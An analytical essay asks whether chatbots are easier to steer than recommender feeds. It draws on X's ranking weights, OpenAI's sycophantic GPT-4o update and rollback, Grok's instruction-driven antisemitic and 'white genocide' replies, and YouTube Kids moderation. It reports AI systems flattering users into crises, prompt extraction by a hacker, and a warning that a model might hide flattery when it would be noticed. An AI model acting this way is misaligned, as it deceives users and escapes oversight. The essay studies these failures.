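# Whether readable outputs make chatbots easier to steer than recommender feeds

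## What is being compared, and what does the argument claim?

A recommender feed is a stream of posts or videos that software selects and orders for each user, usually by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or linger on each item. Examples include Instagram's main feed and the For You page on X, formerly Twitter. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, writes a reply to whatever the user types. Very large numbers of people use both, and developers of both have found their systems behaving in ways they said they did not want.

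The argument is that chatbots are easier to steer than recommender feeds because their faults are easier for outsiders to see. Steering here means getting a deployed system to behave as its developer intends. When a chatbot flatters someone or invents a fact, the user can post the conversation for anyone to read. If a feed favours posts that make people angry, somebody has to compare many posts across many people to notice, because each one is still an ordinary post. The objection is that developers often do not know what a change to a chatbot will do until the public is already using it.

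### How a feed ranks posts

Most large feeds follow one template. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* (2023), after Twitter published part of its code. On Twitter, models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that a given user will like, repost or reply to a given tweet. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and places tweets with higher totals higher in the feed. Instagram calls the same kind of sum a "value model". According to *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on Instagram's ranking, the late stage of each request scores a few hundred candidate posts this way.

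X released far more of its code in August 2026, this time with the weights included, as TechCrunch reported in a story that Slashdot carried as *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through that release, counts about sixty predictions for every post. Four of the weights are enough for an example: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. Suppose a viewer follows three accounts, each with one new post, and the model makes these (invented) predictions:

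| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 3% | 6% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.238 |
| Bicycle repair guide | 8% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.185 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.170 |

For the political post, the sum is 0.015 + 0.300 + 0.040 − 0.117 = 0.238. The post ranks first even though the viewer is least likely to like it, because a 6% chance of a reply outweighs everything else in the table. The photo, which the viewer is most likely to like, ranks last.

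Changing one number can reorder the feed. In July 2026 X added a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. If the viewer and the friend with the holiday photo follow each other, the 1% chance of a reply adds 0.20 to the photo's score instead of 0.05. The photo's score rises to 0.320 and it moves to the top, while the political post keeps its score and drops to second.

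Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of other people who have taken it. A popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes comes from dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* corrects this claim, explaining that reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If someone likes nearly everything, the predicted probability of a like is high for every candidate post, so likes contribute more to the scores throughout that person's feed, whatever a particular post adds. Instagram's engineers built a correction for this and tested it in live experiments.

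Engineers also change the weights often. Narayanan noted that Twitter stored its formula separately from the code for that reason. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), Peter Mick recorded four changes to the weight X gives to a viewer marking a post "not interested", which went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December.

### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

A chatbot gets its behaviour mainly from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a network on a very large body of text until it predicts well how a text continues. This gives the model broad knowledge but no settled manner of answering. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Staff fine-tune the pretrained model on ideal replies written by people or existing models, then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes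 replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published statement of intended behaviour), and whether users like it. Finally, the developer places a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, before every conversation.

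The weights given to training signals matter here as well. Suppose training scores replies by a weighted average of two signals, accuracy and user approval, and a user shares a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on accuracy, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.50. With 40% on accuracy, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.66, and training will push the model towards it. Real training involves more signals, and OpenAI remarks that each "has its quirks".

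The resemblance ends once training is over. X applies its weights every time somebody opens the app, so an engineer who edits one changes the next ranking. A chatbot's reward weights act only during training, when they slightly alter the values of the model's vast number of internal parameters. To change the behaviour afterwards, a developer usually trains the model again, restores an earlier version or rewrites the system prompt. In this respect the feed is more readable than the chatbot, because its last step is a sum with named terms. But the predictions in that sum come from what X describes as a transformer based on Grok, its own family of chatbot models, and nobody can tell from that network's weights why it predicts that a particular person will reply.

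### Four parts of steering

To steer a system, a developer has to know what a change will do before it reaches the public (foresight), notice after release that the system is misbehaving (detection), find the component or change that caused the fault (diagnosis), and alter the system so that the fault stops (correction). A developer can be good at one of these and bad at another.

X's feed went through the last three in 2026. Detection, at least in public, took a research project. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about their values, using a standard list of 19, and scored the posts in each person's For You page and in the plain feed of followed accounts against the same list. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the ranking was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that fitted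 them, a pattern no single post could have shown. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* includes a diagnosis from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He said the largest contributor was the reply predictor, because angry replies brought people more of what had angered them.

The correction was the bonus for friends' posts. Bier called it a "15x boost", although the code adds 15 to a base of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. Bier also said it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer replied that their own feed suggested otherwise, but one person's feed is too little evidence either way. The number was easy to edit, but checking whether the edit had worked required the same sort of comparison across users that had exposed the problem.

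Predicting the effect of a change is no easier for a feed, even when the formula is known. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not necessarily mean two to four times the reach. A score affects reach through a loop in which users react to what they see and the models learn from those reactions, so the actual gain could be less than twofold or more than fourfold. Only Twitter could know the gain, and only if it had run an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest.

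Chatbot developers rely on tests before launch to foresee problems. OpenAI lists scored question sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations and small A/B tests. Chatbots seem to have an advantage over recommender feeds in detecting problems, because any user who reads a reply can spot one. Developers may then be able to correct a problem without diagnosing it, through a rollback, which replaces the deployed model with an earlier version that doesn't have the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o four days after it started releasing an update that flattered users, and it was still investigating the cause when the previous version was back in place.

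### The argument and the reply

With these terms the case for chatbots is short.

1. A person can recognise a chatbot's faults by reading single outputs.
2. People notice faults of that kind quickly.
3. Developers can reverse a fault quickly once someone has noticed it.
4. Therefore developers can steer chatbots more easily than recommender feeds.

The argument mentions feeds only in its conclusion, so it needs a further claim that feeds do worse than chatbots at some step. Feeds are probably no harder to correct. X revised a single weight four times between August and December 2026, and a platform can restore an old weight at least as easily as OpenAI can restore an old model. The chatbots' advantage must therefore lie in detection, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claims that people can see chatbot faults in single outputs and that they notice them quickly.

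Both claims hold for some faults and fail for others. An invented court case is a legible fault, which a reader can recognise from one reply. A slight increase in how often a chatbot agrees with its users might be a statistical harm, which can be detected only by comparing many users or outputs. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of people, can do a great deal of damage. A misalignment of that sort may be too small to see in any one transcript. A reader also has to mind a fault to notice it, and a person whom a chatbot has just flattered may be quite content.

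The reply starts from training.

1. Changes made in post-training spread through a model's behaviour in ways that developers cannot trace in advance.
2. So developers learn of many faults only after release.
3. Learning of a fault quickly is different from foreseeing it.
4. Therefore quick correction does not show that developers have foresight, and steering requires foresight too.

The opening claim is about side effects of training, meaning changes in behaviour outside the task or condition the training was meant to affect. It is plausible because a model uses the same parameters for many kinds of conversation, but experiments are needed to show how far and how unpredictably these effects spread. Unpredictability does not by itself show that side effects will be discovered late, since a developer who cannot predict one may still catch it by testing the finished model before launch. The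 reply therefore also depends on the claim that pre-release tests miss a good deal. OpenAI acknowledges of its own tests, "Our evals won't catch everything".

Even if every step of the reply holds, it does not show that feeds are easier to steer than chatbots. The reply concerns only chatbots, and Narayanan's example suggests that feed developers also lack foresight. Someone could accept both arguments and conclude that chatbots are hard to steer, but easier than feeds. Whether the lack of foresight matters more than the speed of repair depends on how much harm a fault does before anyone corrects it and whether that harm can be undone.

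### Who holds the parts

Neither argument has a standard statement, and some people accept parts of both. OpenAI, for example, has made points that support each. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it defends releasing models step by step and learning from their use. It also writes that it does not assume theory can predict every future alignment problem, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

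Altman is the best-known source for the unfavourable view of feeds. In a 2025 essay on jasmi.news, the writer Jasmine Sun quotes a tweet in which he called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". He makes the same point in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he argues that feeds serve people's short-term preferences so well that they override the long-term ones. Altman runs a company that sells a chatbot, so he has an interest in the comparison. His complaint is that feeds are extremely good at keeping people scrolling. If that is what their owners want, the owners are steering them successfully towards a bad end, so the complaint is not quite about how easy feeds are to steer.

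Sun applies the same point to chatbots, arguing that OpenAI could always have made GPT-4o less sycophantic, and eventually did, but that safety conflicted with the product goals of a company that ships whatever users reward with a thumbs-up. This slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI says that its launch checks included no test for flattery and that it did not intend the result. But the objection has force when applied to feeds. A platform that leaves a harmful ranking in place for years may have failed to see the harm, or may have seen it and liked the engagement figures. Only the years in which the platform failed to see the harm support the claim that readable outputs make a system easier to steer.

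## What can a single transcript prove that a single feed cannot?

One reply that cites an invented court case proves that the chatbot at least sometimes invents cases. The transcript therefore disproves any promise by the developer that this never happens, but not a promise that it is rare.

A screenshot of somebody's feed seldom proves as much as a transcript, because the usual complaint about feeds is that the ranking leaves people angrier or worse informed than they would otherwise be. To check that for one person, a researcher would have to compare the same person after six months with this ranking and after the same six months with a different one. Only one of these can happen, so researchers estimate the other, called the counterfactual, with randomised trials such as A/B tests.

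Claims that chatbots harm people need a counterfactual too, as Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* One experiment he describes randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking with OpenAI's early model GPT-3, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in both conversation groups and did not fall in the other two. So the chatbot reduced loneliness compared with YouTube but made little difference compared with a stranger, and nobody could have learned either result from reading the conversations.

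A single transcript can prove that a chatbot's reply was faulty, meaning that it broke a standard the reader can apply to the reply itself. Whether the fault harmed anyone is a separate question. The harm is clear when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user takes it. It is less clear with flattery, because a friend might have flattered the user just as much.

### How many posts a chatbot fault produces

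How soon the public learns of a chatbot fault depends on how much people use the chatbot, how often the fault occurs and how often somebody posts it:

R = N × p × s

R is the expected number of public reports per day. N is the number of messages users send per day, p is the fault rate (the share of replies that contain the fault), and s is the share of faulty replies that somebody posts.

*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark of everyday uses of AI, reports that OpenAI put N for ChatGPT at 2,627 million in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. The other two values are invented for this example: the fault appears in one reply per million, and users post one in every thousand faulty replies.

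2.6 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 2,600 faulty replies a day

2,600 × 1/1,000 = 2.6 posts a day

R is an average, so some days would bring no posts. If users decide independently whether to post, the chance of at least one post on a given day is 1 − e^(−2.6), or about 93%. A very rare fault would probably become public within a day or two.

A developer could miss this fault before launch, because a test of 10,000 replies has only about a 1% chance of containing an example. The public sends 2.6 billion messages a day, which is equivalent to 260,000 such tests. A chatbot with a hundredth of ChatGPT's traffic would lose most of this advantage. It would still give 26 faulty replies a day, but a user would post one only about once every 38 days.

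Of the three numbers, s is the least certain. A user has to notice the fault, mind it and take the trouble to post it. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that users gave no sign that anything was wrong in 79% of the failed conversations they studied. If the fault is a flattering reply and users post only one in a million of those, then at the same fault rate as before, the public would see about one post a year, although 2,600 people a day would receive flattery.

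The fault rate also can't be worked out from the number of posts. A steady 2.6 posts a day fits the example above, but it fits equally well if the fault is ten times as common and users are a tenth as likely to post it. Growth in use complicates the count further, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates the harm per use from the number of people exposed. It cites OpenAI's figures for difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which the share of undesirable replies was about 60% until July 2025 and about 8% by the end of that year. Over the same two years, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million to roughly 850 million. If each user had as many of these conversations as before, the number of bad replies would have fallen by only about a fifth, even though the fault rate fell to less than a seventh of its old level.

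### How many people it takes to measure a feed's effect

For a feed, the corresponding calculation gives the number of people a trial needs. Imagine a trial that leaves half its participants with the usual ranking, gives the other half a plain chronological feed, and later asks everyone how angry they feel about politics. With two groups of equal size, the requirement is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

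n is the number of people in each group. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers vary. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that if the feed had no effect, the trial would still produce a false positive 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if there is one. The formula includes a 2 because chance affects both groups' averages.

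The effect size is squared because random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of people. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people needed. The middle column of the table shows where a person who started in the middle of the population would end up after a shift of the given size, if answers follow a bell curve.

| Effect size (d) | New position of the middle person | People per group (n) |
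|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 69th percentile | 63 |
| 0.2 SD | 58th percentile | 390 |
| 0.12 SD | 55th percentile | 1,100 |
| 0.02 SD | 51st percentile | 39,200 |

The study of feeds and personal values included 715 X users. A trial that split that many people into two groups would reliably detect only effects of about 0.21 standard deviations or more. Real trials need more people than the table suggests, because participants drop out or ignore their instructions. If only half the chronological group uses the chronological feed, the difference between the groups halves and the trial needs four times as many participants.

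Nobody would notice an effect of 0.02 standard deviations (SD) in their own life, but it could still matter across a population. Suppose 100 million people use a feed that makes each of them 0.02 SD angrier. The number who are more than two SDs above the old average rises from about 2.28 million to 2.39 million, an increase of roughly 110,000. Examining individual feeds would not identify these people, because each is only slightly angrier than they would have been, and more than two million others would have been that angry anyway.

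A large platform can easily put 39,200 people in each group, since it already runs A/B tests on its users. Outside researchers have to recruit participants and persuade them to change their feeds. The formula also applies to chatbots. If a chatbot makes its users 0.02 SD more certain of their opinions, a trial needs 39,200 people per group to detect the effect, however many transcripts users post.

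### What a screenshot leaves out

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes for the top of a search page, to everyone in the United States. Within about a week people were sharing screenshots of summaries that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. Google says AI Overviews work very differently from chatbots because they draw on search results. But as evidence, a screenshot of an AI Overview has the same weaknesses as a screenshot of a chatbot.

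Anyone can fake a transcript. In its post *AI Overviews*, Google acknowledged the glue and rock answers but said that many of the other screenshots were fake. It said, for example, that answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression "never appeared". Quartz listed among the viral answers one that told a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, then quoted Google's denial, which covers answers about depression in general but does not mention the bridge. Google can search its own records, but it has an interest in the result, and an outsider with only the image cannot tell whether the answer was real.

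Google suggested that people who came across such screenshots run the search themselves. Seeing the bad answer again confirms that the fault is real, but not seeing it doesn't prove the screenshot was fake, because Google may have fixed the fault in the meantime. By the time of the post, the company had already made more than a dozen technical changes and removed some answers.

Chatbots' answers can also change for reasons other than a repair to the model. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about false stories, published fact checks of those stories, and asked again. Some then used the fact checks to answer correctly. Grok withdrew one false claim about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said he was not the mayor.

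A genuine screenshot may show an answer that almost nobody would otherwise have received. Google reported that practically no one had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that it had seen nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. A developer still has good reason to fix a fault that someone provoked. But the fault rate in the formula is the share of faulty replies among all the replies people receive, so it cannot be estimated from a collection of answers to trick questions.

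Google found that AI Overviews showed content violating its policies, such as harmful or obscene material, on fewer than one in seven million unique queries. Even that rate would allow up to about 140 violations per billion queries, enough to supply many screenshots. Popular Science's *Study* describes a later test in which about one in ten summaries were incorrect or improperly sourced. This is a different fault and a far more common one, but an ordinary wrong answer looks much like a right one, so people can only tell how often it occurs by checking a sample.

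People are also more likely to share what is funny or shocking. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, passed on a report that AI developers talk privately about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose main danger is an embarrassing screenshot. If developers think this way, public posting will lead them to fix embarrassing faults quickly, but those may not be the most harmful ones.

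Finally, a screenshot rarely shows why the system failed. The rock answer was an exception because it linked to its source, a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. A gushing reply could come from post-training, the system prompt, earlier user instructions cropped out of the picture, or chance in how the model picks its words. Google looked for patterns across many examples to find the causes of its errors.

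### Feeds with faults that anyone could see

A single feed, like a single chatbot transcript, can show an obvious fault. In February 2025, users who opened Reels, Instagram's stream of short videos, found one clip after another of people dying or suffering violent attacks. Many of the clips carried Instagram's own "sensitive content" label, and Instagram's owner, Meta, says its policy is not to recommend violent content. A few minutes with one person's phone were enough to show that the feed was breaking Meta's rules.

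By all three accounts below, Meta announced a fix within about two days of the first complaints, but it did not say what the error had been. The reports disagree slightly about the dates. CNN's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, by Clare Duffy, reports that users complained on Tuesday, 25 February. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* dates the complaints to Wednesday and Meta's apology to Thursday. The Express Tribune's *Meta Apologizes for Surge of Graphic Content on Instagram Reels* (2025) reports that Meta was already saying on Wednesday that it had fixed the error.

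The repair ended the flood, but violent videos kept appearing. In a longer investigation, CBS News identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted short videos of real violence between February and April 2025. Instagram was suggesting more than 300 accounts to users although it had already flagged some of their posts as sensitive. Users told the reporters they had seen such videos against their wishes both before and after the flood. Parents suing social media companies cite an internal 2020 Meta survey in which about 12% of Instagram users reported seeing graphic content.

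Meta fixed one fault involving this sort of video in days, while another lasted for years, even though the clips were equally easy to recognise in both. The flood's sudden start may partly explain the difference, because it made the flood news and probably made its source easier to find. Incentives may matter too. People who run these accounts told CBS that graphic videos hold attention unusually well and that Instagram's ranking rewards them for it. One of them, Matthew Furman, estimated that his pages gained 200,000 followers on the day of the flood.

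YouTube took far longer to deal with faults that parents could see in YouTube Kids, an app it launched in February 2015 as a safer place for children. That May, a group of children's advocates complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Advocacy groups say YouTube Kids App contains explicit, profane videos* (2015) lists their findings, including sexual language in cartoons, jokes about paedophilia and demonstrations of how to make a noose. YouTube replied that staff reviewed flagged videos around the clock and removed any that did not belong in the app.

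The wider public took notice in November 2017, when the New York Times reported that a three-year-old had used the app to watch an imitation of the cartoon *PAW Patrol* in which some characters die (GBH, 2017). James Bridle published an essay on similar videos two days later. On 22 November, in *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, YouTube vice president Johanna Wright (2017) announced that the company had closed more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos. She added that since June it had been withdrawing advertising from videos that misused family characters. The crackdown came less than three weeks after the newspaper story, but two and a half years after the complaint.

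It was also incomplete. The BBC's *YouTube Kids app still showing disturbing videos* reports that its children's news programme found disturbing videos in the app afterwards, including some of cartoon characters with guns and one on sharpening knives. IBTimes UK's *YouTube Kids shows children disturbing videos including 'Mickey Mouse with guns'* dates the finding to 6 February 2018. The following month, Fortune (2018) reported that YouTube had removed the specific videos Business Insider journalists pointed out, but many similar ones remained.

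Researchers measured the delay on YouTube's main site. For *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) had people review almost 4,800 videos, and the reviewers classed 929 as disturbing material aimed at children under six. These had been online for 942 days on average, and YouTube had removed only 20.5% of them. When Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues (2022) looked up the same 929 videos in mid-2021 for *YouTubers Not madeForKids*, 58.8% were still on the site. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the labels, so YouTube may have disagreed with some of them. But disagreement alone is unlikely to explain why more than half the videos survived, since the label covered things like graphic nudity and child abuse.

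The formula for chatbot reports helps to explain the delay. The small children watching these videos were unlikely to report them, so the share of faults reported was probably tiny. The Conversation noted that YouTube had also put the reporting option in a sub-menu. A YouTube executive claimed that less than 0.005% of the videos viewed on YouTube Kids over 30 days were inappropriate, but the article pointed out that the figure might be low largely because of under-reporting.

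Papadamou and colleagues estimated the risk on the main site without relying on complaints. They simulated a toddler who started from a harmless search, such as one for Peppa Pig, and clicked on recommendations at random. The chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten clicks was 3.5%. This estimate is rough because the software that classified the videos was right 84.3% of the time.

The children's videos were also harder to correct, because thousands of people had uploaded them separately and removing one left the others in place. Meta appears to have stopped the Reels flood with a single fix, much as a rollback can stop a chatbot fault.

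These cases show that legibility depends on the particular fault, though the product affects how many of its faults are legible. A chatbot writes every sentence in its replies, so a reader can check any of them and hold the developer responsible for what is wrong. A feed mostly arranges material that other people made, and many of its faults lie in the arrangement. The case that chatbots are easier to steer therefore has to start from a weaker premise, that people can recognise some chatbot faults from single outputs, and probably a larger share than they can for feeds.

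## How fast have visible chatbot faults been reversed?

If people can recognise at least some chatbot faults in a single reply, the case for chatbots then depends on how quickly developers reverse them. The best-documented example is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI published an account within days. Later that year, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) described the same events, drawing on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

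### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began the update by making many slightly different versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

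According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, found it too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish with praise, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The accounts disagree about whether anyone had named the fault before launch, but in both, OpenAI trusted its good numbers over its testers' unease.

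The A/B test detected the change in behaviour but scored it as an improvement. It measured whether users liked the replies and came back for more, and flattery can increase both. These measures are similar to the engagement measures that feeds use. The testers, who read the replies, judged the change more accurately, as the argument for readable outputs would predict. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have quantified their impression, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

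OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman said it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

OpenAI staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that GPT‑4o was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, only about two of them after the company had recognised the problem. That is fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a large number of them probably encountered the faulty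 version.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt before and after the change. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that the earlier text told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the later text told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If both texts are genuine, OpenAI's own instructions may have made the fault worse.

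OpenAI had started the repair before it diagnosed the fault. On Monday several teams met in a temporary war room and reviewed what had gone into HH. According to the Times, they found a single cause, which was that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's public explanation was more tentative. It wrote that the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

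Which explanation is right affects what OpenAI could have foreseen. Suppose reviewers would reject any update that made flattery at least 10% more common, and each of three changes raises it by 4%. All three pass when staff test them separately, but the combined update raises flattery by about 12%. A test of the finished model would catch this only if staff had measured flattery.

### What the rollback left in place

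The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had acknowledged this, writing that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. So GG remained the default until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking.

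The conspicuous flattery lasted five days, while the milder kind lasted more than four months, perhaps partly because it gave people less to post about. The first warnings had come in March, in a wave of emails to Altman and other executives from delighted users, who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Times that the emails put the behaviour "on our radar", but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

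The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how many crises a less flattering model would have prevented, and the April update, HH, cannot explain all of them. Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. Still, measuring the repair only by the five days it took to remove HH leaves out the period in which many of these crises happened.

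Several experts warned at the time that the quick fixes would not be enough. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, told Goldman that fully dealing with sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that a model simply told not to flatter might learn to avoid flattery only "when it'll be obvious". If it did, people could no longer recognise the fault from a single reply.

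In October 2025 Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said that GPT-5 still could not detect harmful patterns over long conversations. That weakness is hard to find by reading single replies, because each may look reasonable by itself.

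The correction also hurt OpenAI commercially, because some users found GPT-5 cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman had already said that ChatGPT could be a friend again because the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and OpenAI began letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

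### Why GPT-4o stayed until 2026

OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users objected so strongly that it brought the model back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). When it announced GPT-4o's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

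In April the most vocal users pressed OpenAI to withdraw a flattering update, but in August the most vocal users, probably different people, wanted a flattering model back. Users had only a few days to grow attached to the April update, whereas by August some had relied on GPT-4o for months. Developers therefore have a reason unrelated to engineering to correct faults early.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, nine and a half months after the April rollback. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. If that is a share of the 800 million weekly users the Times reported in late 2025, it comes to about 800,000 people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users trying to build substitutes before the deadline.

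Business customers kept GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The models that other companies build into their products through OpenAI's API, a paid connection for software developers, follow separate timetables. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 17 February 2026 as the removal date for a version called chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI will shut down the last two general-purpose GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027. They date from August and November 2024, before either of the flattering updates.

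### Grok's instructions in 2025

OpenAI's fault came from training. Elon Musk's company xAI was faster to repair several faults in its chatbot Grok that came from written instructions. Grok answers questions in public on X, so anyone can read the replies. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an early case from February 2025, when users asked Grok to display its reasoning about who spread misinformation and found an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, then an engineer at xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction and that the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

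The next change took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service HBO Max. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it replied about attacks on white farmers. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI made fixes the same day and that the replies appeared to have stopped spreading by Thursday. Late that day, xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

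Golbeck had already worked out roughly what had happened. A chatbot's answers normally vary from one attempt to the next, but Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever people asked, so she concluded that somebody had written the answer into its instructions. One strange reply would have revealed the fault but not its cause. Outsiders could compare many replies within a day because the replies were public and the fault was so frequent.

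xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Less than two months later it had a worse failure. On 7 July, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, a code update brought some old instructions back into use. The following day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

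Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation, posted late that Friday. Staff had run ablations, removing parts of the system to see which ones caused the behavior, and these led them to a few lines in the instructions. Those lines told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to write engaging replies that sounded human. Grok copied the hatred in hateful posts when it replied to them.

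This diagnosis was much more specific than the one OpenAI could offer for HH, because staff can delete sentences from a prompt one at a time. However, it is xAI's account of its own failure. Czopek points to another possible contributor. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

People can read a prompt and still misjudge its effects. An instruction to match the tone of a post helped to produce Grok's praise for Hitler, though it sounds harmless and OpenAI's prompt reportedly contained something similar in April. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. Being able to change a prompt quickly is useful for repairs but also dangerous, because one employee's edit in the middle of the night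 can alter the replies everyone receives.

A week after the replies stopped, xAI announced that it had changed the prompts of its newer model, Grok 4, to deal with two further faults (Willison, 2025). When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet, found a viral meme about the July episode and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". This fault existed only because the public had noticed and shared the earlier one. When users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject.

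### Gemini's images of people

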